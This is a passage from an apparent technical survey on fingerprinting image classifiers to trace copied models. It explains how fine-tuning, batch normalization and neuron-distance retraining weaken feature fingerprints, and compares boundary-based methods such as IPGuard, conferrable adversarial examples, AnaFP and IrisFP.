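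In tests on suspects with two true ancestors, such as a model fine-tuned from another fine-tuned model, and pools of 50 candidates, the method's set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 members. An investigator could adapt this to fingerprint pairs by starting from the same photographs for every candidate and shuffling the match results for each photograph. For list B, the set should contain the two leaders and leave out the five candidates at 0.10.

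Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee against missing a true source, but it holds only as the number of prompts grows large. It doesn't prevent wrong candidates from entering the set. If the true source is absent and one unrelated model is consistently a little closer to the suspect than the others, enough prompts will make that difference significant. The best candidate in list C could enter the set this way, so the investigator still needs controls.

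Chen and colleagues made each pair of pictures from one candidate alone, so a pair made for the clean model may well match on the backdoored one too. To choose between two such closely related candidates, she could search for a pair that has nearly the same features in one model and clearly different features in the other. Such pairs may be hard to find if the models differ very little, and she would need to test them on suspects built from each model before relying on them.

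## How retraining and distance-based defences break the fingerprint

The investigator makes her fingerprints from a candidate's published weights. If a developer has retrained the copied layers, the suspect's extractor differs from the published one, and the fingerprints may not work on it. The developer may have retrained the layers only to make the suspect more accurate, or to hide its source.

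### What has to survive

A fingerprint image works only if the suspect's extractor still gives it features near zero, and a fingerprint pair only if the extractor still gives both pictures nearly the same features. Suppose retraining changes the toy suspect's extractor so that the fingerprint image for its true source has features (1.5, 0.2) instead of (0, 0). With the same last layer, the probabilities become 0.933, 0.055 and 0.012, and the output Gini rises from 0.007 to 0.61. That is close to the 0.664 from a wrong candidate's image, so the true source now looks like a wrong candidate.

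Both fingerprints fail when the retrained extractor gives different features to inputs that had the same features in the source. The feature values themselves can change. For example, if retraining doubled every feature, zero would still be zero and two nearly equal lists would still be nearly equal, so both fingerprints would work as before.

Optimised pictures are probably more fragile in this respect than photographs. Training favours features that are useful on the suspect's own training pictures. The source's features are often useful for photographs similar to those pictures, so they tend to persist on such photographs. Optimised pictures look like static, and nothing in the training keeps their features at zero.

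### Retraining some or all of the layers

Wang and colleagues tested their fingerprint images on two retrained suspects. One classified 43 traffic signs and was retrained from VGG16 with the first ten of 16 layers frozen. The other classified 102 kinds of flower and was retrained from ResNet50 with every layer fine-tuned. The output Gini was always above 0.839, whereas some wrong candidates had scored as low as 0.443 on suspects with frozen extractors.

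Suspects can produce such a value without being certain. An answer spread evenly over k of n classes has a Gini of 1 − k/n, so a traffic-sign answer spread evenly over six signs scores 0.86. That is still far above the cut-off of 0.1. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the true source still had the lowest score, so it isn't clear whether ranking the candidates would have helped.

The traffic-sign suspect still had some of its source's features, but in earlier layers than the one the fingerprint targets. Wang and colleagues altered pictures to make the suspect name a chosen wrong sign. They succeeded most often, 43.7% of the time, when they matched the source's features at layer ten, the last frozen layer. They did worse at deeper layers, which retraining had changed. The fingerprint image fails because it targets features in one of these changed layers, just before the final one.

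Aiming for zero features at layer ten instead wouldn't solve the problem, because the suspect's retrained layers would turn those zeros into some constant output, which needn't be flat. Fingerprint pairs made at layer ten avoid this problem because the retrained layers receive nearly the same input for both pictures and should give nearly the same output.

Developers often have good reasons to retrain. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, suspects trained on CIFAR10 averaged 77.5% accuracy with a frozen extractor and 87.3% after fine-tuning its last block of layers. The dogs-and-cats suspects built on VGG16 did not improve, going from 98.91% to 98.67%. Microsoft's tutorial, which Wang and colleagues followed for one of their suspects, fine-tunes every layer by default, so they had to switch to a frozen extractor for their test.

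Retraining more layers also takes more data. With 50 pictures of each face instead of 90, Wang and colleagues got 97.69% accuracy when they trained only the last layer, but 19.1% when they also retrained the two layers before it. A developer with a small, specialised data set is therefore more likely to have frozen the extractor, though the investigator often won't know how much data the developer had.

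Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the last one to five blocks of each extractor to measure the effect on fingerprint pairs. The test generally identified fewer sources as they fine-tuned more blocks. Fingerprints that rely on a model's decision boundary have a similar weakness, since fine-tuning and pruning can move the boundary (*IrisFP*, 2026).

Studies that compare a network's features before and after fine-tuning help explain this. *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks* (2020) examined networks fine-tuned to classify art. Their features changed more in deeper layers, but the fine-tuned networks stayed much closer to their starting point than networks trained from scratch did. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) likewise found that models fine-tuned from the same weights have similar features.

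Transformers mostly follow the same pattern. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) found that fine-tuning changed the deeper layers of image transformers most, but transformers first trained on two very large image collections also changed markedly in their early layers.

These findings are only partly encouraging for an investigator. A fine-tuned suspect keeps much of what it inherited from its source model, but it loses the most in the deep layers, where the candidate source models differ most from one another. The studies also measured similarity on ordinary pictures, so they may overstate how well the features of optimised pictures survive fine-tuning.

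### Reusing fewer layers

A developer can also discard the deepest copied layers and build new ones on what remains. Removing one block barely affects identification, but when two were removed, Chen and colleagues identified only 83 of 126 sources. They had frozen all the remaining copied layers, so the features at that depth were exactly the source's. The true source's pairs should therefore still match, but many of the wrong candidates' pairs match too, because the early layers of different networks have much in common.

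Chen and colleagues divided AlexNet and ResNet18 into five blocks each, the VGG models into six, DenseNet121 into 11 and MobileNetV2 into 18. Removing two blocks therefore takes away 40% of the blocks in AlexNet but 11% in MobileNetV2. They report only the total of 83, so an investigator can't tell how a particular candidate would fare.

This limits what she can do about a retrained suspect. She can make pairs from earlier layers, which fine-tuning changes less, but those pairs separate the candidates less well.

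### Batch normalization

Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning shrank the true source's lead, measured by eccentricity, much more for suspects built on ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121 than for those built on the AlexNet and VGG models. They suggest that batch normalization is the reason, because only the first three have it between their convolutional layers.

A batch-normalization layer rescales each value x that passes through it:

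BN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Training adjusts γ and β like other weights. According to *Partial transfusion* (2021), μ and σ are instead the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of pictures during training. The layer also stores running averages of both, which it uses after training.

Fine-tuning on new pictures replaces those stored averages. Suppose the source has μ = 2, σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, and a ReLU follows. A fingerprint image that produces x = 1.5 is normalized to −0.5, which the ReLU turns into the desired zero. If the new pictures change μ to 1 and σ to 0.5, the same x is normalized to 1, so the feature is no longer zero even though no weight has changed.

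A low learning rate, meaning small training steps, doesn't stop retraining from overwriting the source's batch normalisation averages, because it doesn't control how fast they update. By default in PyTorch, each batch moves the stored averages a tenth of the way towards that batch's own mean and variance. After 50 batches, the source's values make up only about 0.5% of each stored average. Freezing γ and β doesn't always prevent this either, because a layer with fixed weights can still be in training mode and keep updating its averages.

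*K for the Price of 1* (2018) reports accuracy on four tasks for MobileNetV2 with a new last layer, first with the original averages and then with averages adjusted to the new data. The adjustment lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 38.3% on types of aircraft, raised it from 45.0% to 57.2% on CIFAR100, and made almost no difference on flowers. Adjusting the averages can therefore noticeably change an extractor's features even when its weights are frozen.

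However, batch normalization doesn't always destroy the source's features. ResNet18 uses it, yet pictures computed from the original ResNet18 still fooled the suspect that Wang and colleagues had fully fine-tuned to classify ants and bees. Photographs of insects are probably similar enough to the source's training pictures to leave the averages nearly unchanged, while handwritten digits would change them more.

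Chen and colleagues also didn't test their explanation separately, which they could have done by fine-tuning the same networks with the averages held fixed. Without that comparison, other differences between the two groups, such as the shortcuts in ResNet18, might account for part of the effect.

### How far the weights move

The size of the change matters more than the number of retrained layers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of both the ants-and-bees suspect and the 102-flower suspect and got very different results.

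| Fully fine-tuned suspect | Passes through the data | Learning rate | Pictures that caused the chosen error | Pictures that caused any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants and bees | 25 | 0.001 | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| 102 flowers | 150 | 0.01 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because with only two classes any misclassified picture ends up in the chosen class. The gap is still wide there. Wang and colleagues attribute the ants-and-bees result to the short training and low learning rate, which changed the weights only slightly. But the suspects also differ in their source, their task and how far the pictures were allowed to change, so the training schedule may not explain the whole gap.

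They don't report an output Gini for the fully fine-tuned ants-and-bees suspect, and the fingerprint images may have fared worse than the altered photographs.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues also suggest that the fingerprint remains detectable after small changes to the weights. They used a learning rate of 0.001 when fine-tuning up to three blocks and lowered it to 0.00001 for four or five to keep training stable. For some sources, the test did better with more blocks fine-tuned, and they suggest this is because the smaller steps changed the weights less overall.

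This kind of suspect can also be very accurate. On CIFAR10, suspects with five blocks fine-tuned at the low rate averaged 92.4% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for those with frozen extractors. A developer who fine-tunes at a low rate to improve accuracy may therefore unintentionally leave the fingerprint intact.

An investigator who learns from the suspect's documentation that the developer fine-tuned the whole model still doesn't know whether her test will work. She would learn more from the learning rate, the length of training, and how similar the new pictures are to the source model's training pictures.

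### Neuron-distance retraining

Wang and colleagues also designed a kind of retraining that deliberately moves the suspect's features away from the source's. They wanted to stop attackers from using the source to fool the suspect, but the method hides the source as well. The developer starts with a finished suspect that has frozen layers, unfreezes all of them and trains again on the same pictures. The objective is:

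minimise the cross-entropy, subject to D > D_th

D = Σ ‖ |W| ∘ (T_K(x) − S_K(x)) ‖, summed over the training pictures x

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is low when the suspect gives the right class a high probability. T_K(x) and S_K(x) are the source's and the suspect's features at layer K, the deepest layer the developer originally froze. D measures the distance between these features, and D_th is the minimum distance the developer requires.

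The list |W| has one number for each feature, the sum of the absolute values of the weights that carry it to the next layer. The symbol ∘ means that each difference is multiplied by its feature's number. In the toy suspect, the first feature has weights 2, 0 and −1, so its number is 3, and the second has weights 0, 1 and 1, so its number is 2. If the source gives a picture the features (3, 0.5) and the suspect gives it (1, 0.5), the difference of 2 in the first feature counts as 6. The same difference in the second feature would count as 4.

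This weighting makes a change to a feature count more when the next layer relies on that feature. Without it, training could satisfy the constraint by changing features that hardly affect the answer. Wang and colleagues weight all values equally in convolutional layers.

Training can't easily enforce a hard limit, so they use a penalty, as they did for their misclassifying pictures. In effect, the developer minimises:

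cross-entropy + λ · max(D_th − D, 0)²

The second term is positive while the suspect's features are too close to the source's and becomes zero once D reaches D_th. A higher D_th protects the suspect better but can make it less accurate, so the developer can raise D_th gradually until accuracy becomes unacceptable. The constraint applies only at layer K, but Wang and colleagues found that the earlier layers also moved away from the source.

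| Suspect | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pictures that caused a chosen error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | 98.55% | 95.69% | 92.6% | 30.87% |
| 1,000 irises | 88.27% | 91.0% | 100% | 12.6% |

The face suspect lost 2.86 percentage points of accuracy, while the iris suspect became more accurate. Retraining the face suspect took about two hours, compared with several minutes for normal training, but the developer has to do it only once. The method is an incomplete defence against being fooled, since 91.45% of the altered face pictures still caused some error.

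It worked much better against the fingerprint. The true source's images now gave an average output Gini above 0.9846 for both suspects. For the 65-class face suspect, this is the highest possible value, 1 − 1/65. An average can reach the maximum only if every output does, so the suspect put practically all its probability on one face for each fingerprint image, even though these images were designed to produce no features.

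The same number means less for the iris suspect. With 1,000 classes, the maximum Gini is 0.999, and an answer spread evenly over just 15 irises has a Gini of 0.985. The suspect's answers were therefore far from uniform, but not necessarily certain.

Neuron-distance retraining is most useful to a developer when ordinary fine-tuning would leave the suspect with poor accuracy. The face suspect was about 20 points less accurate after ordinary fine-tuning of every layer than after neuron-distance retraining. Much of this difference is probably because neuron-distance retraining starts with a suspect that already recognises the faces.

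### The test on 21 suspects

Chen and colleagues tested neuron-distance retraining against their fingerprint pairs, using 21 suspects trained on CIFAR10. They changed the objective slightly, to:

cross-entropy − λ · D, with λ = 0.000001

This version has no threshold, so training always gains something by moving the features further away.

They compared it with input distortion, which does not change the suspect's weights. The service randomly crops each uploaded picture to 85% of its area and enlarges the result to the normal size. An ordinary photograph usually keeps its label, but an optimised picture depends on a precise pattern of pixels that cropping disturbs.

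The investigator might respond by making pairs from earlier layers, hoping the features there have changed less, so Chen and colleagues tried pairs from each of the last three blocks.

| Defence | Sources identified, pairs from last block | Second-last block | Third-last block | Average accuracy of suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 20 | 15 | 77.5% |
| Input distortion | 13 | 11 | 10 | 72.3% |
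| Neuron-distance retraining | 7 | 5 | 5 | 79.1% |

Guessing among seven candidates would identify three sources on average and could easily identify five. It would identify seven or more only about 2% of the time, so pairs from the last block may still carry some information about the source after neuron-distance retraining. But suspects that share a source aren't independent trials, so this evidence is weaker than the 2% figure suggests.

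Using earlier layers didn't help against either defence. For neuron-distance retraining, this is consistent with Wang and colleagues' observation that the earlier layers change too. For input distortion, cropping alters the picture before it reaches any layer, so the fingerprint is vulnerable at every depth.

Input distortion lowers accuracy by 5.2 points, and the test still does much better than guessing. The investigator can also detect the distortion, because a service that crops at random may give different labels when she uploads the same picture several times. She could then take the most common label for each picture, or optimise her pictures over many random crops, as Croft and colleagues did with face-cropping programs. Chen and colleagues leave such adaptive methods to future work.

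Wang and colleagues tested a related defence, which deletes random pixels and takes a majority vote over three attempts. They measured only how well it stops misclassification, so its effect on fingerprints is unknown. Accuracy with missing pixels also depends heavily on the task. The face suspect kept 91.4% accuracy with about 40% of pixels missing, while the iris suspect fell to 51.93% with only 2% missing.

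Neuron-distance retraining produced suspects that were 1.6 points more accurate than the frozen ones in this test. But a developer who is willing to retrain loses about eight points of accuracy by choosing this version of the defence over ordinary fine-tuning of one block, which gave CIFAR10 suspects an average of 87.3%. The eight-point figure is rough because the training settings may differ between the two experiments.

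### Is it the distance or the retraining?

Neuron-distance retraining both adds the distance term and retrains every layer, and neither study separates the effects of these two changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that retraining all the weights may itself act like fine-tuning.

Retraining alone seems to break the fingerprint in some cases. The 102-flower suspect had no distance term, and its output Gini was above 0.839 for every fingerprint image. The distance term may also matter. When Wang and colleagues raised D_th for the face suspect, attackers found it harder to produce a chosen error. But that result concerns altered photographs, and they started from the frozen suspect, not one retrained without the distance term.

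In the version by Chen and colleagues, λ is so small that a distance of 1,000 would change the objective by only 0.001. They don't report how large the distances were, so the term may have had a large effect or almost none.

A large distance doesn't guarantee that the fingerprint is gone, either. Suppose retraining divides the toy suspect's features by ten and multiplies its last layer's weights by ten. A picture with features (3, 0.5) now has (0.3, 0.05), and the suspect gives the same answers as before. The constraint measures a large change, with a weighted distance from the source of about 81, compared with 6 in the earlier example. Yet zero features are still zero, and every fingerprint still works perfectly. The high Gini values show that training didn't rescale the features this way in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but a developer should check the fingerprint directly instead of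 trusting the distance.

A fair test would start from the same frozen suspects and retrain them with and without the distance term, using the same learning rate and number of passes. If the fingerprint disappears in both cases, a developer can remove it by fine-tuning alone. If it disappears only with the distance term, gentle fine-tuning leaves a suspect traceable, and an untraceable suspect is more likely to have been made so deliberately.

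### When no candidate matches

When the fingerprint is broken, the test results usually look the same as if all seven candidates were wrong. The output Gini is high for every candidate, or no match proportion stands out. The match proportions needn't be close to zero. For a dogs-and-cats classifier, all seven might be between 0.5 and 0.8.

The investigator would also see high Gini values for every candidate if the true source were missing from her pool or if the suspect had no source. Wang and colleagues write that such values mean either that the source is not in the pool or that the developer did more than train a new last layer. An uneven bias is a third possibility. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases, because in each one either the fingerprints weren't made for the suspect's extractor or the last layer hides the match.

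Even a frozen extractor from the pool can produce this result, as it did for the two house-number classifiers whose source Fu and colleagues missed. An attacker can also remove a fingerprint deliberately. *IPRemover*, by Zong, Chow and colleagues, showed that methods aimed at fingerprints can defeat some fingerprints that had withstood ordinary fine-tuning.

A spoiled test is more dangerous in a closed pool because the investigator always names the candidate with the best score. She would have named the wrong source for up to 14 of the 21 suspects after neuron-distance retraining. Chen and colleagues don't report how high the wrong candidates scored, so it isn't clear how many of these errors a threshold would have caught. If she suspects retraining, she should apply a threshold even when she is sure the source is in the pool.

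She can test how strongly a negative result counts against a candidate by retraining the candidates herself. From each one, she builds several classifiers for a similar task, some fine-tuned gently and others at a higher learning rate for longer, and runs her fingerprints on them. A negative result is evidence against a candidate if the fingerprints still work after the heaviest retraining a developer would plausibly do, but it is almost no evidence if they fail after light fine-tuning. Controls with frozen extractors can't show this because they only test whether the fingerprints work on an unchanged source.

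She can also test pairs from several depths, as she would if she didn't know how many layers had been copied. If only one candidate's pairs match at an early block, and they stop matching at later blocks, the developer may have retrained that candidate's later layers, though matches at early layers are weak evidence.

The difficulty applies to black-box tests. An investigator who gets access to the suspect's weights, for instance through a court, can compare them directly with each candidate's. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* found that the weights of fine-tuned models stay close to one another, while those of models trained from scratch are much further apart. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) tested a weight-based method on ten pre-trained models with 12 fine-tuned descendants each. The method recovered the family links with an F1 score of 81.7%, a measure that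 accounts for both missed and false links. Those descendants came from ordinary fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work after neuron-distance retraining.

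## Tracing copies made by querying the original

Feature fingerprints can't trace an extracted copy, because it is a new network with its own features. But the copy learns the source's answers, including its mistakes. Suppose the source labels a blurred photograph of a cat "dog". A copier who uses that photograph trains the copy to answer "dog" too, whereas someone training an independent model uses the true label. Over many pictures, this pulls the copy's decision boundaries towards the source's. An investigator can therefore check whether the two models switch from one label to another near the same inputs. This check compares labels directly, so it only works if the suspect uses the same classes as the source.

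### Pictures just across the boundary

Many later methods build on a design by Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *IPGuard*. They start with a picture that the source assigns to class i, choose another class j, and change the pixels to make this quantity as small as possible:

ReLU(Z_i − Z_j + k) + ReLU(max Z_t − Z_i), where t runs over all the other classes

Z stands for the source's logits. The first term is zero when class j's logit exceeds class i's by at least k, and the second is zero when no third class has a higher logit than i. When both terms are zero, the picture lies just across the boundary between i and j.

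Suppose a photograph of a cat has logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for ship, and k is 1. The first term is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 and the second is 0. The search might end at logits of 3, 4 and 1, where both terms are 0 and the source classifies the image as "dog", with the dog logit 1 above the cat logit.

The investigator makes 100 such pictures, records the source's labels and sends the pictures to the suspect. The matching rate is the share of pictures for which the suspect gives the same label as the source. It differs from the match proportion used for fingerprint pairs, which compares the suspect's two answers with each other. The investigator needs white-box access to the source but only the top label from the suspect.

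Choosing k involves a trade-off common to most boundary fingerprints. A picture very close to the boundary is distinctive because other models' boundaries lie elsewhere, but slight retraining can move the boundary past it and change its label. A picture far across the boundary keeps its label after retraining, but unrelated models are also more likely to give it that label. As Cao and colleagues raised k, matching rates increased for both modified copies and unrelated models. The copies' rates rose faster at first and the unrelated models' rates later, so a middle value usually worked best.

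One test used a source trained on CIFAR-10, 15 copies modified by fine-tuning or pruning, and 80 unrelated classifiers. The matching rate was 100% for every fine-tuned copy and every copy pruned by removing individual weights. Removing 7/16 of the filters, which are groups of weights that each respond to one visual pattern, lowered the rate to 71%. No unrelated classifier exceeded 9%, even though 50 of them had the source's architecture. For a source trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the lowest rate for a copy was 90% and the highest for an unrelated model was 1%.

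Later papers mostly report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Cao and colleagues point out that the AUC doesn't show how wide the gap is between the scores of copies and independent models. It is 1 whether the lowest-scoring copy is 62 percentage points above the highest-scoring independent model, as in their CIFAR-10 test, or only one point above. An investigator needs a wide gap because she has to set her cut-off before she knows what kind of suspect model she will test.

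All of these copies started from the source's weights. Cao and colleagues left extraction for future work and suggested that an attacker might escape the test by distillation, which trains a new network to reproduce the source's outputs.

Lukas and colleagues later tested their own implementation of IPGuard on copies trained from scratch on the source's labels. The fingerprint barely distinguished these copies from independent models, with an AUC of 0.63. On average, the copies gave the expected wrong label for 17.6% of the pictures, and independent models gave it for 16.3%. The source's labels for ordinary photographs probably don't determine the copy's boundary precisely enough to control how it labels pictures so close to that boundary.

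### Mistakes that only copies repeat

Lukas and colleagues looked for pictures on which copies repeat the source's mistake and independent models don't. They call these pictures conferrable adversarial examples. They knew of no way to calculate in advance whether a mistake would carry over, so they trained models of both kinds and measured it. In their CIFAR-10 test, they trained 18 copies on the source's labels and 18 independent models on the true labels. Each picture's score is:

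(share of copies that give the wrong label) × (1 − share of independent models that give it)

If 17 of the 18 copies and one of the 18 independent models give the wrong label, the score is 0.944 × 0.944, or about 0.89. A mistake scores zero if every model makes it or if no copy repeats it.

This score can't guide gradient descent, because a tiny change to a pixel usually changes no labels. The search therefore uses the models' outputs instead of their top labels. For each class, it multiplies the copies' average output by one minus the independent models' average output, then changes the picture to raise this product for one class. Two further terms move the source away from its original answer and keep the copies in agreement with the source. No pixel value can change by more than ε.

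The final step keeps only pictures that score at least 0.95. With 18 models of each of the two kinds, a single exception lowers the score to 0.944, so a picture has to work on all 36.

The pictures work less well on models that were not used in the search. With ε at 0.01, new copies gave the expected label for 85% of the pictures and new independent models for 42%. With ε at 0.15, the figures were 98% and 75%. Larger changes therefore make copies more likely to give the expected label, but they have the same effect on unrelated models.

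A model guessing at random among ten classes would match only 10% of the time. Lukas and colleagues suggest that independent models match more often than this partly because many mistakes confuse similar classes. A model that misclassifies a cat is more likely to label it a dog than a truck. A matching rate of 50% is therefore no evidence of copying here, and they set the cut-off at 75% for an ε of 0.025.

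On retrained copies, this fingerprint reached an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. It also survived four kinds of fine-tuning and the removal of 80% of the weights. Removing 90% left the copy below the minimum accuracy set for a stolen model to count as useful.

The fingerprint also withstood most forms of extraction. Lukas and colleagues tried three published extraction attacks, copies with different architectures, and copies trained only on the source's top labels. They also made copies using CINIC, which has the same ten classes but additional pictures. The CINIC copies matched the fingerprint more often than copies trained on the source's own pictures, although they were about two percentage points less accurate.

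A second test used 100 classes from a low-resolution version of ImageNet. Copies retrained with the source's architecture matched 97% of the time, and copies with the VGG19 architecture matched 76% of the time. Independent models matched between 34% and 61% of the time. Every copy still scored higher than every independent model, but the smallest gap was only 15 points.

Two kinds of copy escaped the CIFAR-10 test:

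- The copier can use adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered pictures so that small changes no longer alter its answers. When Lukas and colleagues trained copies this way from scratch, the matching rate fell to 15%. These copies were 89.75% accurate and the source was 89.30% accurate, so the copier gave up nothing to escape.
- The copier can start from a public model that already recognises everyday objects and train it on the source's labels. This defeated the fingerprint when the copier used the source's own training pictures, but not when the copier used CINIC. The public model passed 80% accuracy after one pass through the data, and Lukas and colleagues suggest that it needed too few updates to pick up the source's mistakes.

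A low matching rate therefore doesn't rule out copying if the suspect's maker might have used either method. Adversarial training is a common way to make a classifier more reliable, so a copier might use it without intending to hide anything.

A service could also try to recognise the fingerprint pictures and refuse to answer them. Lukas and colleagues trained a detector that reached an AUC of 0.67 when ε was at most 0.025. They consider this too unreliable to use, since the service would also reject many ordinary customers' pictures. Larger values of ε made the fingerprint pictures easier to detect.

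### Comparing answers to ordinary pictures

An investigator who uses unaltered photographs needs neither the search nor white-box access. In *Fingerprinting Classifiers With Benign Inputs*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2023) extended their earlier method of choosing pictures that eliminate as many candidates as possible. The investigator needs only a version of each candidate that she can query freely.

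They tested verification, which they call detection, and identification on 35 public ImageNet classifiers and 1,046 variants of them. They made the variants by, for example, fine-tuning, pruning or quantizing a classifier, or compressing each picture before the classifier received it. They kept only variants that lost less than 15% of the original's accuracy.

If the suspect is exactly one of the models she holds, detection takes at most three queries and identification at most five. When the service returns its top five labels, one query is enough to identify 90% of the model families, each made up of a classifier and its variants.

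The harder case is a variant that she has never seen. It may disagree with its own source on some pictures, so she can no longer eliminate a candidate after one different answer. Maho and colleagues instead measure how strongly the suspect's answers depend on the candidate's. If the service returns only a top label, they record whether each model classified each picture correctly. They then compute:

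D = 1 − I/H

I is the mutual information between the two records, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. H is their joint entropy, which measures how much the pair varies. D is 0 when the two records are identical and 1 when they are independent.

Suppose the candidate is right on 30 of 100 pictures and wrong on 70. One suspect is right on 27 of the 30 and five of the 70. D for this pair is about 0.61, so even strongly related models can have a D well above 0. A second suspect is right on 12 of the 30 and 28 of the 70, which is 40% of each group. Knowing whether the candidate is right on a picture therefore doesn't help predict whether this suspect is, and D is 1.

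The choice of pictures matters because almost every model classifies easy pictures correctly and gives nearly random answers on very hard ones. For detection, Maho and colleagues used the mix in this example, in which the candidate classified 30% of the pictures correctly and 70% incorrectly. For identification, they used the pictures on which the known models disagreed most. The method can't work on a task so easy that every classifier is almost perfect, because there would be too few mistakes to compare.

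With the detection threshold set so that 5% of wrong guesses would pass, the method recognised 95% of true variants after 150 queries using the top label alone. It needed 110 queries with the top three labels and 140 with the top five. Longer lists contain more information, but the investigator has to estimate more probabilities from the same number of answers, since there are four combinations of outcomes to count with one label and 36 with five.

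For identification, they put 30 of the 35 classifiers in the candidate pool and used the other five to test whether the method would correctly name no source. They again set the threshold to allow a 5% error rate on suspects whose source was not in the pool. When the source was in the pool, the method named no wrong candidate after 200 queries, but it gave no answer for about 10% of suspects. Without a threshold, it named the right source 94.7% of the time with 100 queries and 99.1% with 500. Testing the candidates one at a time would have taken about 3,000 queries on average.

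Maho and colleagues also compared their detection test with an IPGuard-style fingerprint, using a faster search to make the fingerprint's pictures. Both methods did about equally well on pruned and quantized models. The IPGuard-style fingerprint did worse when the service added noise to several copies of each picture and took a vote, which distorts the boundary. With 100 queries, the detection test, which uses ordinary pictures, recognised at least 85% of the variants of every kind.

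None of the variants Maho and colleagues tested was an extracted copy, meaning a network trained from scratch on the source's answers. They assume that the person hiding the model can retrain it only to a limited extent. Their results show that ordinary pictures can trace modified models, but not whether they can trace extracted copies. In the benchmark by Godinot and colleagues, the best method caught 59% of copies trained only on labels, which suggests that tracing extracted copies would be much harder.

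### Calculating the distance to the boundary

Cao and colleagues chose k by trying different values. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how far across the boundary each picture should go. Their method, AnaFP, starts with a training picture x that the source classifies with high confidence. It finds δ, the smallest change that alters the source's label, so x + δ lies on the boundary. The fingerprint is x + τδ, where the stretch factor τ is greater than 1.

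The picture must move far enough past the boundary to keep its new label when the source is modified. Suppose a modification can shift each logit by up to ε (a different quantity from the pixel limit above). The new label's logit might fall by ε while the old label's rises by ε, so the new label's logit must start more than 2ε above the old one's. This lead grows by about c for each unit of distance past the boundary, so it is about (τ − 1)·c·‖δ‖.

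The picture must also stay close enough to x for independent models to keep giving it the original label. Suppose they all favour that label by at least m at x, and that their logits change by at most L per unit of distance. By the time the picture has moved τ‖δ‖, the original label's logit may have fallen by Lτ‖δ‖ and a rival's risen by the same amount. The original label is safe if twice this amount is less than m. Together, the two conditions give:

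1 + 2ε/(c‖δ‖) < τ < m/(2L‖δ‖)

Suppose ‖δ‖ is 0.5, c is 4, m is 6 and L is 3. If fine-tuning shifts the logits by up to 0.4, τ must be between 1.4 and 2. If a heavier modification shifts them by up to 1.2, the lower limit rises to 2.2, so no value of τ meets both conditions. An extracted copy is likely to cause this problem because its logits can differ from the source's much more than a fine-tuned copy's do.

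Nobody can measure ε, m and L over every possible model, so Yang and colleagues estimate them from six modified copies and six independent models. With strict estimates of m and L, no picture met both conditions. With median estimates, they got 56 usable pictures and an AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10. Still looser estimates gave 1,158 pictures but a lower AUC of 0.896. With medians, roughly half the independent models in the pool fall short of the assumed margin, so the formula helps choose the distance but no longer guarantees the result.

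AnaFP was tested on 120 modified copies and 120 independent models for each source. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 1.000 for pruned copies, 0.979 for fine-tuned copies and 0.983 for adversarially trained copies. It was 0.756 for distilled copies, which are the closest of these to extraction, and fell to 0.689 when the source was pruned before distillation. At the cut-off reported for distilled copies, AnaFP detected 80% of them but also flagged 22% of independent models.

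The result for adversarial training doesn't contradict Lukas and colleagues, who trained a new network from scratch. Yang and colleagues describe adversarial training as modifying a stolen model by updating its weights. A copy that starts from the source's weights probably keeps more of the source's decision boundary than one trained from scratch.

On CIFAR-100, AnaFP's AUC for distilled copies was only 0.596. Godinot and colleagues' much simpler method, AKH, reached 0.592 using ordinary pictures that the source misclassifies. For a ResNet-18 source, AnaFP took 33 minutes to make its fingerprint and AKH took 20 seconds. AnaFP's careful choice of distance helped identify fine-tuned copies but made almost no difference for distilled ones.

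### Where many boundaries meet

*IrisFP* tries to ease the trade-off by moving the picture in a different direction. Most earlier methods place a picture near the boundary between two classes, while *IrisFP* places it near the point where the boundaries of all the classes meet. There, one class can have a clear lead even though the picture isn't deep inside that class's region.

With ten classes, a picture near a single boundary might get a probability of 0.45 for dog, 0.43 for cat and 0.015 for each of the others. Dog leads by 0.02, so a small modification could reverse the order. A picture near the point where all the boundaries meet might get 0.2 for dog and 0.089 for each of the others. Dog's probability is lower there, but its lead is larger, at 0.11.

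The method first alters a photograph until the source's output is close to a chosen distribution of this kind. It then makes four slightly different versions of the result and steers each towards a randomly chosen class. The source might label the five pictures dog, ship, cat, dog and frog. An independent model with different boundaries is unlikely to reproduce this pattern, even if it matches one or two of the labels.

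Next, the method keeps the groups of pictures that best separate nine modified copies from nine independent models. It divides the difference between the two average matching rates by a combined standard deviation, so a group scores well if the gap is large and consistent. It also sets a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose the copies match 80% of the pictures in a group on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the independent models match 20%, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The cut-off is the average of the two rates, weighted by one over each standard deviation:

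(0.8/0.2 + 0.2/0.1) / (1/0.2 + 1/0.1) = 0.4

The cut-off is nearer to 20% because the independent models vary less. A suspect's final score is the share of groups that pass. The experiments used 40 groups of five, or 200 queries in total.

The AUC ranged from 0.854 to 0.963 across five image collections and two convolutional architectures, and was 0.887 for a transformer. The modifications again included fine-tuning, pruning, distillation and adversarial training.

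The scores in *IrisFP* and the AnaFP paper aren't directly comparable, even though the papers share some authors. Both also tested ADV-TRA, an earlier fingerprint that uses a series of pictures crossing several boundaries, and its results show how much the tests differ.

| Fingerprint | Data | Tested by | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | CIFAR-10 | Yang and colleagues | 0.979 | 0.756 | 0.983 |
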